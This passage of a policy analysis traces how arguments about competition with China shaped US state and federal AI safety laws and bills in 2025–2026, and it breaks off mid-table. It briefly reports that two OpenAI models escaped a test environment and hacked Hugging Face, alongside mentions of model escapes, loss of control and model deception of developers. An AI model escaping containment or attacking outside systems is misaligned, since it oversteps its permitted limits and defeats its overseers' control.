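OpenAI made the China argument most fully. On 11 August 2025 its chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would "benefit from regulations that burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards" (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Lehane also asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if rules had held back California's aerospace industry.

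Lehane's proposed remedy weakens his argument about China. He wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code, which he said contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. If those requirements slowed OpenAI enough to help China, they would do so whether the EU or California imposed them. His remaining complaint was that developers would have to satisfy several governments at once. OpenAI (2025) made this complaint clearer the next day in a public post that warned of a patchwork of rules from 1,000 state bills.

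SB 53 gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal rule in place of the state's incident-reporting duty if the rule is at least as strict. The EU code does not qualify, and the law's other duties still apply.

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, three business associations that opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it, used a Chinese company to argue almost the opposite. They cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company could build a powerful and potentially risky model, and concluded that a revenue threshold would miss some of the developers that mattered. The governor's working group had used the same example to warn against thresholds based on company size. The associations' argument supports covering more developers, although a broader bill would also have drawn more opposition. The associations warned separately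 that foreign adversaries might steal the confidential reports that companies sent to the state.

Another association, the Chamber of Progress, warned in a letter reproduced by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) that uncertainty about the bill's definitions could push AI development "out of state or abroad". The association did not say which country would gain.

Nobody named China at the bill's last committee hearing, on 11 September. Lobbyists for four industry groups spoke for only a few sentences each, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair, came closest when she asked whether "nefarious actors from someplace in the world" with less than $500 million in revenue would escape the law. She also asked how legislators could know they would not stifle innovation.

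Wiener answered that a disaster would provoke a backlash against AI much harsher than his bill, so safety was in innovators' interest. He conceded that someone could always go rogue, but said the law would cover the large models that leading companies were known to be building. When the Republican Joe Patterson asked about developers outside California, Wiener repeated a point from the SB 1047 debate, that the law applied to anyone doing business in the state. This answer is less convincing for a Chinese developer that does no business in California, but nobody pressed him on it. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

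The harmful race that Anthropic described in its letter of support was between companies. It argued that without the law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that SB 53 would hold all of them to practices many already followed. Wiener similarly said that the bill turned the companies' voluntary promises into a level playing field. Both treated competitive pressure as a reason for a common rule, whereas it is usually cited in this debate as a reason against regulation. Their argument works within California's jurisdiction, but the law would not relieve a company's worry about a competitor in Beijing.

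### Newsom's reasons for signing

Newsom named no foreign rival when he signed the bill or in his earlier veto message. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) said the law built on his experts' report, balanced innovation with public safety, and made up for the lack of national standards. He thought it would help the state protect national security, and he encouraged the legislature to align it with any federal standards adopted later, without weakening it.

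*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office's announcement of the new law, repeats the veto message's figure of 32 leading AI companies in California. It also includes his claim that the state could regulate AI while the industry thrived. California's economic stake in AI was thus compatible with either a veto or a signature.

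### Did lighter duties defuse the argument?

One explanation for the different outcomes is that the China argument could work against a bill as strict as SB 1047 but not against one as light as SB 53. SB 53 requires no approval before release, and a developer may publish its risk summary on the same day as the model, so it is hard to explain how the law would give China time to catch up. The timing also fits this explanation, since OpenAI wrote its letter while the bill still included audits and fines of up to $10 million, and nobody mentioned China at the hearing that followed the amendments.

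The other explanation, which has somewhat better evidence, is that concern about China never decided the matter. The September amendments addressed ordinary complaints about cost, penalties and confidentiality, which companies would have raised even if China had no AI industry. Newsom gave reasons other than China for both of his decisions. China also became a more impressive rival between those decisions, but he was no less willing to sign.

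Under either explanation, the argument may still have played a smaller role. Companies may have used it in private to win some of the concessions, in which case it weakened the law without stopping it. The public documents are not enough to determine whether they did.

OpenAI, which had made the argument, changed its position in 2026. That July, two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models and have stronger cybersecurity during training and testing.

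OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A year earlier it had warned that state rules would help China by burdening American companies, but that argument did not stop it from asking a state to impose measures it knew to be slow and expensive. The hack may have outweighed its worry about China. OpenAI may also have seen an advantage, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the same safeguards, as Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, pointed out.

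Newsom has moved in the same direction. In 2026 he signed SB 813, which creates a system of state-approved organisations to verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register. Neither law requires developers to be audited, as Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. In September he ordered officials to study mandatory checks.

Newsom's office announced their recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations go well beyond SB 53 and in some respects beyond SB 1047. The state would set minimum standards and require independent testing from training onwards. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Newsom's accompanying statement attacked President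 Trump for leaving regulation to the companies and did not mention China.

These are proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether they become law. They will be a better test of the China argument than SB 53 was. If heavy duties give that argument its force, it should return in strength when legislators debate a shutdown power. For now, a run of incidents in which models escaped from tests seems to have changed Newsom's position. The narrowing of SB 53 has also begun to matter. A loss of control now counts as a critical incident in its own right only if it causes death or injury, so a developer might not have to report an escape like the one in July.

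### New York rewrites its bill

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored it. Like SB 53, it required developers to have a safety framework and report incidents, but it was stricter in several ways. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for breaking its transparency rules could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

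The bill originally covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). SB 1047 had used the same test. A developer with little revenue but a very expensive model would therefore have faced the full set of duties.

Hochul did not act for six months. She then proposed replacing almost the whole text with SB 53's, according to City & State (2025). Lawmakers agreed to use California's law as the base, but kept the 72-hour deadline and won a new office to oversee developers. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on condition that the legislature pass the changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final law uses California's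 definition of covered models. Davis Polk explains that the new office sits in the Department of Financial Services and can accept federal standards for incident reports. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, describes the agreed version as narrower and less punitive than the June bill, and says it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

There is good evidence that industry influenced the rewrite of the RAISE Act. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reported that Hochul's proposals to scale the bill back followed lobbying by technology companies. City & State adds that SB 53 had changed significantly at the request of powerful AI developers, so by copying it Hochul also adopted concessions companies had already won in California.

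There is much less evidence that competition with China influenced Hochul. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, in which she objected to the bill's drafting because it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her solution did address the version of the China argument that OpenAI had made to Newsom, because making New York's law nearly the same as California's reduced the patchwork of state rules. But companies also prefer a single set of rules for reasons unrelated to China, so Hochul could satisfy them without believing that the US lead was at stake.

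She also signed a week after President Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws. Had she accepted his administration's argument that state rules endanger American leadership, she could have vetoed the bill. Other states have since adopted similar rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, credits SB 53 with inspiring frameworks in New York and Illinois, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three states as having enacted laws on frontier AI.

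### Taking the argument to voters

Opponents of state rules also made the China argument to the public. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements that warned of an AI race with China and urged Americans to "protect America's competitive edge". Its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead", according to Transformer.

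That August, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised more than $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". An affiliate, Build American AI, paid social media influencers to spread messages about China. Meta set up two super PACs, one devoted to California.

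Leading the Future's main target was Bores, who ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a US House seat in Manhattan. Its donors were angry about his AI legislation, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Groups with ties to Anthropic spent more than twice as much to help him. AInauten's *The $27 million Al proxy war over Alex Bores* gives the totals for both sides, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports a third large sum:

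| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.15 million |
| PACs with ties to Anthropic | For Bores | $19.26 million |
| PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | For his opponent, Micah Lasher | $10 million |

Lasher won the primary by 39.1 per cent to 35.0. The race was the second most expensive House primary on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

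Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but the race is poor evidence that the China argument wins votes. Only advertisements that made the argument could test it, and a group can attack a candidate because of an AI law without mentioning AI or China in its advertisements. The money was also nearly equal once Bloomberg's is included, at about $18 million against Bores and $19 million for him. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, endorsed Lasher, which probably mattered more to many voters than AI did. Democrats also care less than Republicans about American leadership in AI, so Manhattan was an unpromising place to campaign on it.

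The attacks may have helped Bores at first. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) says his popularity surged after the super PAC targeted him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautions against reading his defeat as a simple victory for AI money or as a sign that future candidates would avoid supporting safety rules.

Results elsewhere were no clearer. By late June, AI-related super PACs had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections, $22 million of it from "pro-innovation" groups and nearly $28 million from "pro-safety" groups. Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies had received very little in return across 35 elections. The New York race was the only one where the two sides had opposed each other directly.

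Spending on this scale could still influence legislators even if it persuaded no voters. Bores warned that the campaign against him would deter other state lawmakers and members of Congress from regulating AI. A legislator who had seen $8 million spent against a colleague might drop a bill and cite China as the reason, which would make the China argument look more persuasive than it was. In California, at least, the threat of such spending had no obvious effect. Less than three months after Bores lost, Newsom was asking officials how to make independent checks on AI developers compulsory.

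## The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

In May 2025, four months before Newsom signed SB 53, Republicans in the US House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban became known as the AI moratorium, although it would have halted state laws, not AI development. The idea came from a 2024 proposal by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute. The House passed the bill without a separate floor vote on the ban.

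Supporters of the proposal argued that a "patchwork" of state rules would slow American companies and help China. Congress turned it down in July and again in December. Trump then ordered his administration to challenge state laws, and in March 2026 he asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development.

A company that sells a model nationwide has to follow every state's rules. At the May 2025 Senate hearing, Sam Altman told Ted Cruz that it was "very difficult to imagine" OpenAI complying with "50 different sets of regulation", as Brown and O'Brien reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025). His objection was to the number of rulebooks, which a strict national law would address as well as a lenient one. But the moratorium came with no national law. No state had yet enacted a law on frontier models either, so for the companies closest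 to the race with China, the patchwork of state rules was still mostly a prediction.

### The moratorium in the Senate

Senate Republicans were passing the budget bill through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is meant for provisions that affect the budget. Cruz's committee therefore made the ban a funding condition. States that wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure and broadband would have had to stop regulating AI, according to News From The States. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what such a bill may contain, allowed a narrower version of the ban to stay. But the funding condition gave some Republicans another reason to object, because they disliked putting popular internet grants at risk, Axios (2025) reported.

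Supporters of the ban often mentioned China. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump and marketing chief of an AI start-up, wrote that it would stop California and New York "from handing our future to Communist China". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would let companies develop technology for the military "without interference from anti-innovation politicians". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also supported it publicly. Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), an Associated Press analysis, quotes Fournier's and Lutnick's posts and reports that the White House and the leaders of both chambers at first backed the ban.

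According to Punchbowl News' *The Republican rift on AI*, preemption was "supposed to be a layup" for a party that hates regulation and had a president urging it to beat China.

### Republicans who wanted to beat China and keep state laws

The ban's Republican opponents generally did not dispute that the country was in a race with China. "I think everyone in the conservative movement agrees we need to beat China," Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the Associated Press. "I just think we have different prescriptions for doing so."

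Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the Republican opposition and gave mostly domestic reasons for it. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), a statement from her office, she warned that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". The statement does not mention China. Nashville's music industry had championed Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes while the states had acted.

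She objected to blocking the states "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy, which implies that she would accept preemption in exchange for federal protections. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, similarly wanted limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce, with states free to handle matters that affect their own residents.

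Other Republicans gave more weight to the states' interests. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's press secretary in his first term, organised a letter against the ban from most of the country's Republican governors. Inside Privacy counts 17 Republican governors among the opponents, along with 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states. Many of these officials would have lost powers they were already using, federal money, or both.

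Distrust of the technology companies united many of the others. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Thierer, who had proposed blocking state regulation, said this hostility to Big Tech had been "the differentiating factor".

Few of these objections concerned the dangers of frontier models. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene came closest when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years and that tying the states' hands was potentially dangerous. The vote is therefore better evidence that a legislator can accept the China argument and give it little weight than that Republican senators wanted safety requirements for frontier developers, for which it is poor evidence. Blackburn could name the Tennessee law she was protecting and the people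 it helped, while supporters of the ban did not say how much state laws would delay an American developer.

### How a close contest became a 99 to 1 vote

On 29 June, two days before the vote, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban from ten years to five and to exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness. Blackburn dropped her plan to remove the ban altogether, according to Axios (2025).

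The agreement lasted about a day. Its exemptions applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and Axios (2025) reported that this wording drew most of the criticism. A law such as the ELVIS Act could have qualified for an exemption but lost it because it burdened AI companies. On Monday Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, and Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, filed an amendment to strike the ban. Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", a reference to websites' existing legal shield (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*). That night Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell.

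The Senate voted on the ban after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July. Cruz withdrew the compromise and then joined almost every other senator in voting to remove the ban. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, but he opposed Trump's whole budget bill, so his vote may not have been an endorsement of the ban.

The result was closer than the final count suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 Democrats and independents opposed the ban, four Republicans were enough to remove it. A few days earlier, Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) had named four of the ban's most ardent Republican opponents: Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. Two more, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, co-sponsored the amendment that removed it. If only those six had joined the Democrats and independents, the amendment would have passed 53 to 47. Had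 the compromise kept Blackburn and won over two of the others, the amendment would have failed on a 50 to 50 tie. This count is rough because other Republicans may have had doubts they did not voice.

People on both sides thought the ban could have survived. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. He had an interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer, whose children's advocacy group Common Sense Media opposed the ban, also said that only hours earlier it had looked likely to survive. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the episode a "near-enactment". After the compromise collapsed, supporters had nothing to gain by voting for the original ban, and doing so would have put them on record against children's groups and their own governors.

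Trump, who wanted his tax cuts by 4 July, did not try to save the ban either. Cruz said the president had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" the night before the vote, and Davis said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. After the vote, the White House said Trump was "fully supportive" of the bill without the ban.

Cruz still used the China argument in defeat. He listed China among those who had "hated the moratorium", along with Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". He did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had fought it. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington technology think tank, told StateScoop that America could not win a race with China if it chose to "shackle its AI companies with a patchwork of conflicting state regulations".

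Cantwell cited the same goal to argue against the ban. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she said that removing it would allow Congress to write a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership".

### The defence bill

In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing AI laws, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). This time they hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year and members are reluctant to vote down. Trump supported the idea in a social media post on 18 November, warning that China would easily catch up unless one federal standard replaced the patchwork of state laws.

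House Republicans failed to get the ban into a defence bill, according to Semafor, even though an argument about a foreign rival should have had its best chance there. Semafor also reported that some Republicans warned of federal overreach. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming who sits on Cruz's committee, favoured basic federal rules but thought states should be free to go further. That would leave companies facing different rules in different states, which is the problem preemption is supposed to solve.

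The language never came to a separate vote, so the number of members who opposed it is unknown. But its failure shows that the July result was not due only to one senator changing her mind overnight.

### An order that needed no votes

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, with Cruz beside him in the Oval Office. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI, but does not name China. It states that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", and that state rules create a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". Trump also argued that some state laws force "ideological bias" into AI models and that some reach beyond the state's borders, which are reasons that have little to do with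 a race.

The order set several parts of the government to work:

- The attorney general had to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, as far as the law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider withholding grants from states with such laws, unless those states agreed not to enforce them.
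- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when federal law overrides state rules that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national standard for reporting and disclosure by AI developers that would override conflicting state laws.

The last of these tasks matters most for frontier models, because reporting and disclosure are the core of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The broadband condition revived the kind of pressure that had helped turn Republican senators against the moratorium.

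Trump also took a concession from the Blackburn compromise. Under his order, the legislation that the administration proposes to Congress will leave state child-safety laws alone. But this exemption applies only to the proposal, so the Task Force can still sue over any state law that conflicts with the aim of a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

The argument about China had hardly changed since July, but its audience was now the president rather than the Senate. Governors, parents' groups and musicians could put pressure on senators, who had to vote, and the proposal could fail if a single senator withdrew support. None of them could stop a president from signing an order he already favoured. This suggests that the China argument has more effect when those who accept it can act alone than when they need a majority.

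The comparison is imperfect because Republicans had tied the moratorium to Trump's most important bill of the year. Fighting for it might have endangered his tax cuts, whereas the order put no other legislation at risk. The order also achieved much less than the moratorium would have, because a president can direct agencies and lawyers but cannot cancel a state law. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) mocked headlines that said Trump had done so. Until Congress passes a preemption law, the administration must persuade a court that a particular state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute.

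### The March 2026 framework

The order also told Sacks and the president's science adviser to draft a legislative proposal, which returned the question to Congress. The White House published the proposal on 20 March 2026 as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It calls on Congress to prevent "a fragmented patchwork of state regulations that would hinder our national competitiveness". An accompanying announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), warns that conflicting state laws would undermine "our ability to lead in the global AI race".

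The framework would preserve much of what the Republican opponents wanted to protect in 2025. States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, decide where data centres go, and set rules for their own use of AI. The framework also proposes federal protection against unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, which was one of Blackburn's main concerns.

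The framework is far less accommodating on frontier safety. States could not regulate AI development, because the White House considers it "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". They also could not penalise a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its model. Congress would not create a new body to regulate AI. National security agencies would study frontier models and plan for the dangers, partly by consulting developers, but the framework does not recommend requiring developers to test, report or submit to an audit.

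If Congress adopted this proposal as written, laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably be preempted, with no federal safety requirement to replace them. The framework makes concessions on the subjects that had motivated Republican senators and keeps the ban on those they had said least about.

Supporters repeated the link to China. Crowdfund Insider's *President Trump Introduces National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework Aiming for Federal Oversight* (2026) quotes one who said Congress had to act to "beat China in the global AI race". Karen Kerrigan, the president of the Small Business and Entrepreneurship Council, instead cited the more than 1,500 AI bills introduced in states and localities and the cost of complying with them. That argument is stronger for a small company than for a frontier developer, which can afford lawyers in every state.

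Blackburn had meanwhile drafted a national AI bill of her own, which the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) considered the clearest example of how the framework might become a statute. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* objected that the bill contained "countless new mandates" and would hand China the lead in AI. The complaint in 2025 had been that 50 sets of rules would help China. R Street, which supported preemption, was now saying the same about a single national set, which suggests that it had cared at least as much about the strictness of the rules as about their number.

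Within days, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned that a lack of consensus in Congress could doom the proposal. In June, one House member from each party offered a draft that would preempt state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In late October, the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* noted.

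### What the order has done so far

On 24 April, the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed on 9 April against a Colorado AI law. The law, due to take effect on 30 June 2026, required companies to prevent and report "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as hiring, mortgages and student admissions. The law firm Proskauer (2026) believed the department's move was the first federal attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law.

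In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) quoted an official who said that success "in the AI race will depend on removing barriers". But its legal claim rests on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The department argued that Colorado required companies to prevent even unintended differences between groups while exempting algorithms designed to increase diversity. A judge can decide that claim without considering China. In a post quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), Sacks objected to making AI models "alter truthful output to comply with DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and did not mention the AI race.

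After the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit, Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against the company until the court had ruled on its request for an injunction, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The state legislature later repealed the provision on discrimination and rewrote the law. The lawsuit may have sped up these changes, but it wasn't the only cause, because the Miami Herald (2026) reported that legislators were already expected to introduce reforms within days when the department joined.

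The FTC's statement was due on 11 March, but its commissioners did not vote to publish a draft for comment until 1 July, when they approved it 2 to 0. According to PPC Land (2026), they argued that a company might be deceiving its users if it secretly steered a model's answers towards an ideological goal, and suggested that Colorado's revised law could force companies to do this. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, replied that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws.

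In August the Justice Department sided with xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). Blackburn had praised the states for acting on deepfakes, among other issues, when Congress would not. Neither Colorado's law nor Minnesota's imposes a safety requirement on frontier models.

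The order's influence on bills that states never passed is harder to judge. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* reported that bills were stalling in Republican-led states in early 2026, while the administration was preparing its list of onerous laws. Legislators there may have feared losing federal money or offending Trump, or they may have disliked the bills. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told the outlet that he supported a federal standard but that "silencing states is not the answer".

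The order deterred few other states. By June, six months after Trump signed it, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In New York, for example, Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act a week after the White House published its framework.

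## Federal bills to test and audit frontier models

Preempting state laws would matter less for safety if Congress replaced them with its own requirements, which several members have proposed. In December 2024 Mitt Romney, a Republican senator from Utah, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have let the government stop the release of a dangerous model.

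### Safety in the name of dominance

Romney's co-sponsors were Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, both Democrats, Jerry Moran, a Republican from Kansas, and Angus King, an independent from Maine. Their bill used the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations as SB 1047. It covered models that were general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cyber security, and it would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The official text, U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), describes the review:

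1. The office designs a test of whether a model makes it easier to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat than it would be without the model.
2. The developer runs the test before release and sends in the results.
3. The office may then review the model's safeguards, and has 90 days to finish.
4. If the safeguards are too weak, the office may prohibit the release. The developer can ask for a second review and can appeal to the commerce secretary, and each of these may take another 90 days.

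A developer that failed the first review and then tried both remedies could therefore wait about nine months. The sponsors expected most models to be approved much faster. They promised a "presumption of approval" and compared the process to CFIUS, the government committee that screens foreign investments for security risks, according to the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Even a single 90-day review would have lasted about half as long as Baidu waited for China to approve ERNIE Bot.

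The sponsors cited foreign adversaries both to justify the bill and to limit it. They warned that hostile governments could use an advanced model to make weapons, or could steal one. The bill would therefore have required developers to meet cybersecurity standards, and companies selling advanced chips or cloud computing to check the identity of foreign customers. But the sponsors also wrote in the bill that the American industry should be able to "maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries". The Office of Sen. Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists keeping the industry "dominant" as part of the new office's mission. None of the five senators named China in their statements introducing the bill.

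Legislators' focus on adversaries may also have narrowed the tests. The bill let the office require tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, all of which a hostile government or a terrorist group could exploit. The office could not require tests for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model itself.

The bill covered any frontier model available to users in the United States, so a Chinese developer would have faced the same review as an American one before a U.S. release. This partly answered the complaint that safety rules burden only Americans. The review could not have delayed the release of the Chinese developer's models in China or their use by the Chinese government.

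The bill expired with the session on 3 January 2025, fifteen days after Romney introduced it, so Congress had no time to act. Romney, who had called the bill a starting point for discussion, left the Senate the same day. The bill grew out of an earlier proposal by Romney, Reed, Moran and King, described in the Office of Sen. Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Hassan joined the four senators when they turned the proposal into a bill.

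### Compulsory testing without the rival

On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which put much less emphasis on foreign competition. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a classified testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over a model's code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

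Mark Beall had asked the House for a classified testing programme three months earlier, and Hawley and Blumenthal's version would be compulsory. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer would have to submit its model but could still release it after a poor result. Within 360 days the department would recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include stricter measures such as licences. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would also develop options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

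The bill lists a foreign adversary as one of several groups that might turn AI into a weapon. It also lists loss of control, attempts by a model to deceive its developers, threats to infrastructure and damage to the labour market as dangers. Neither the bill nor the senators' statements in the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) present another country as a competitor. Hawley attacked Big Tech and said national security, civil liberties and labour protections must not "take a back seat to AI". Blumenthal, who in 2023 had cited adversaries as a reason not to pause AI development, complained that companies had rushed unsafe products to market.

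The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) records no later action. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had attacked audits and risk assessments at his May hearing, which is enough to explain the lack of progress. A few warnings about China would probably not have changed his mind, since he already believed that such rules helped China.

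### A federal standard in exchange for preemption

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to combine safety requirements with the preemption that Republican leaders wanted. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Days before they published the draft, President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported.

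Only one of the draft's six sponsors mentioned China, and she did so to argue for preemption. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws. Obernolte and Trahan spoke more generally about leading the world and setting the global standard. None of the six argued that developers should have safety duties because China was catching up.

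The draft's critics hardly discussed China either. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft the day it came out because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, opposed the preemption of state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, as saying that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

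Republican leaders were unenthusiastic. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to preempt "bad local policies" but planned to take his AI legislation from the Energy and Commerce Committee rather than from Obernolte. The two sponsors had offered each party something it wanted, but neither party's leaders accepted in June.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the one below. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the details:

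| Developer | Size test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
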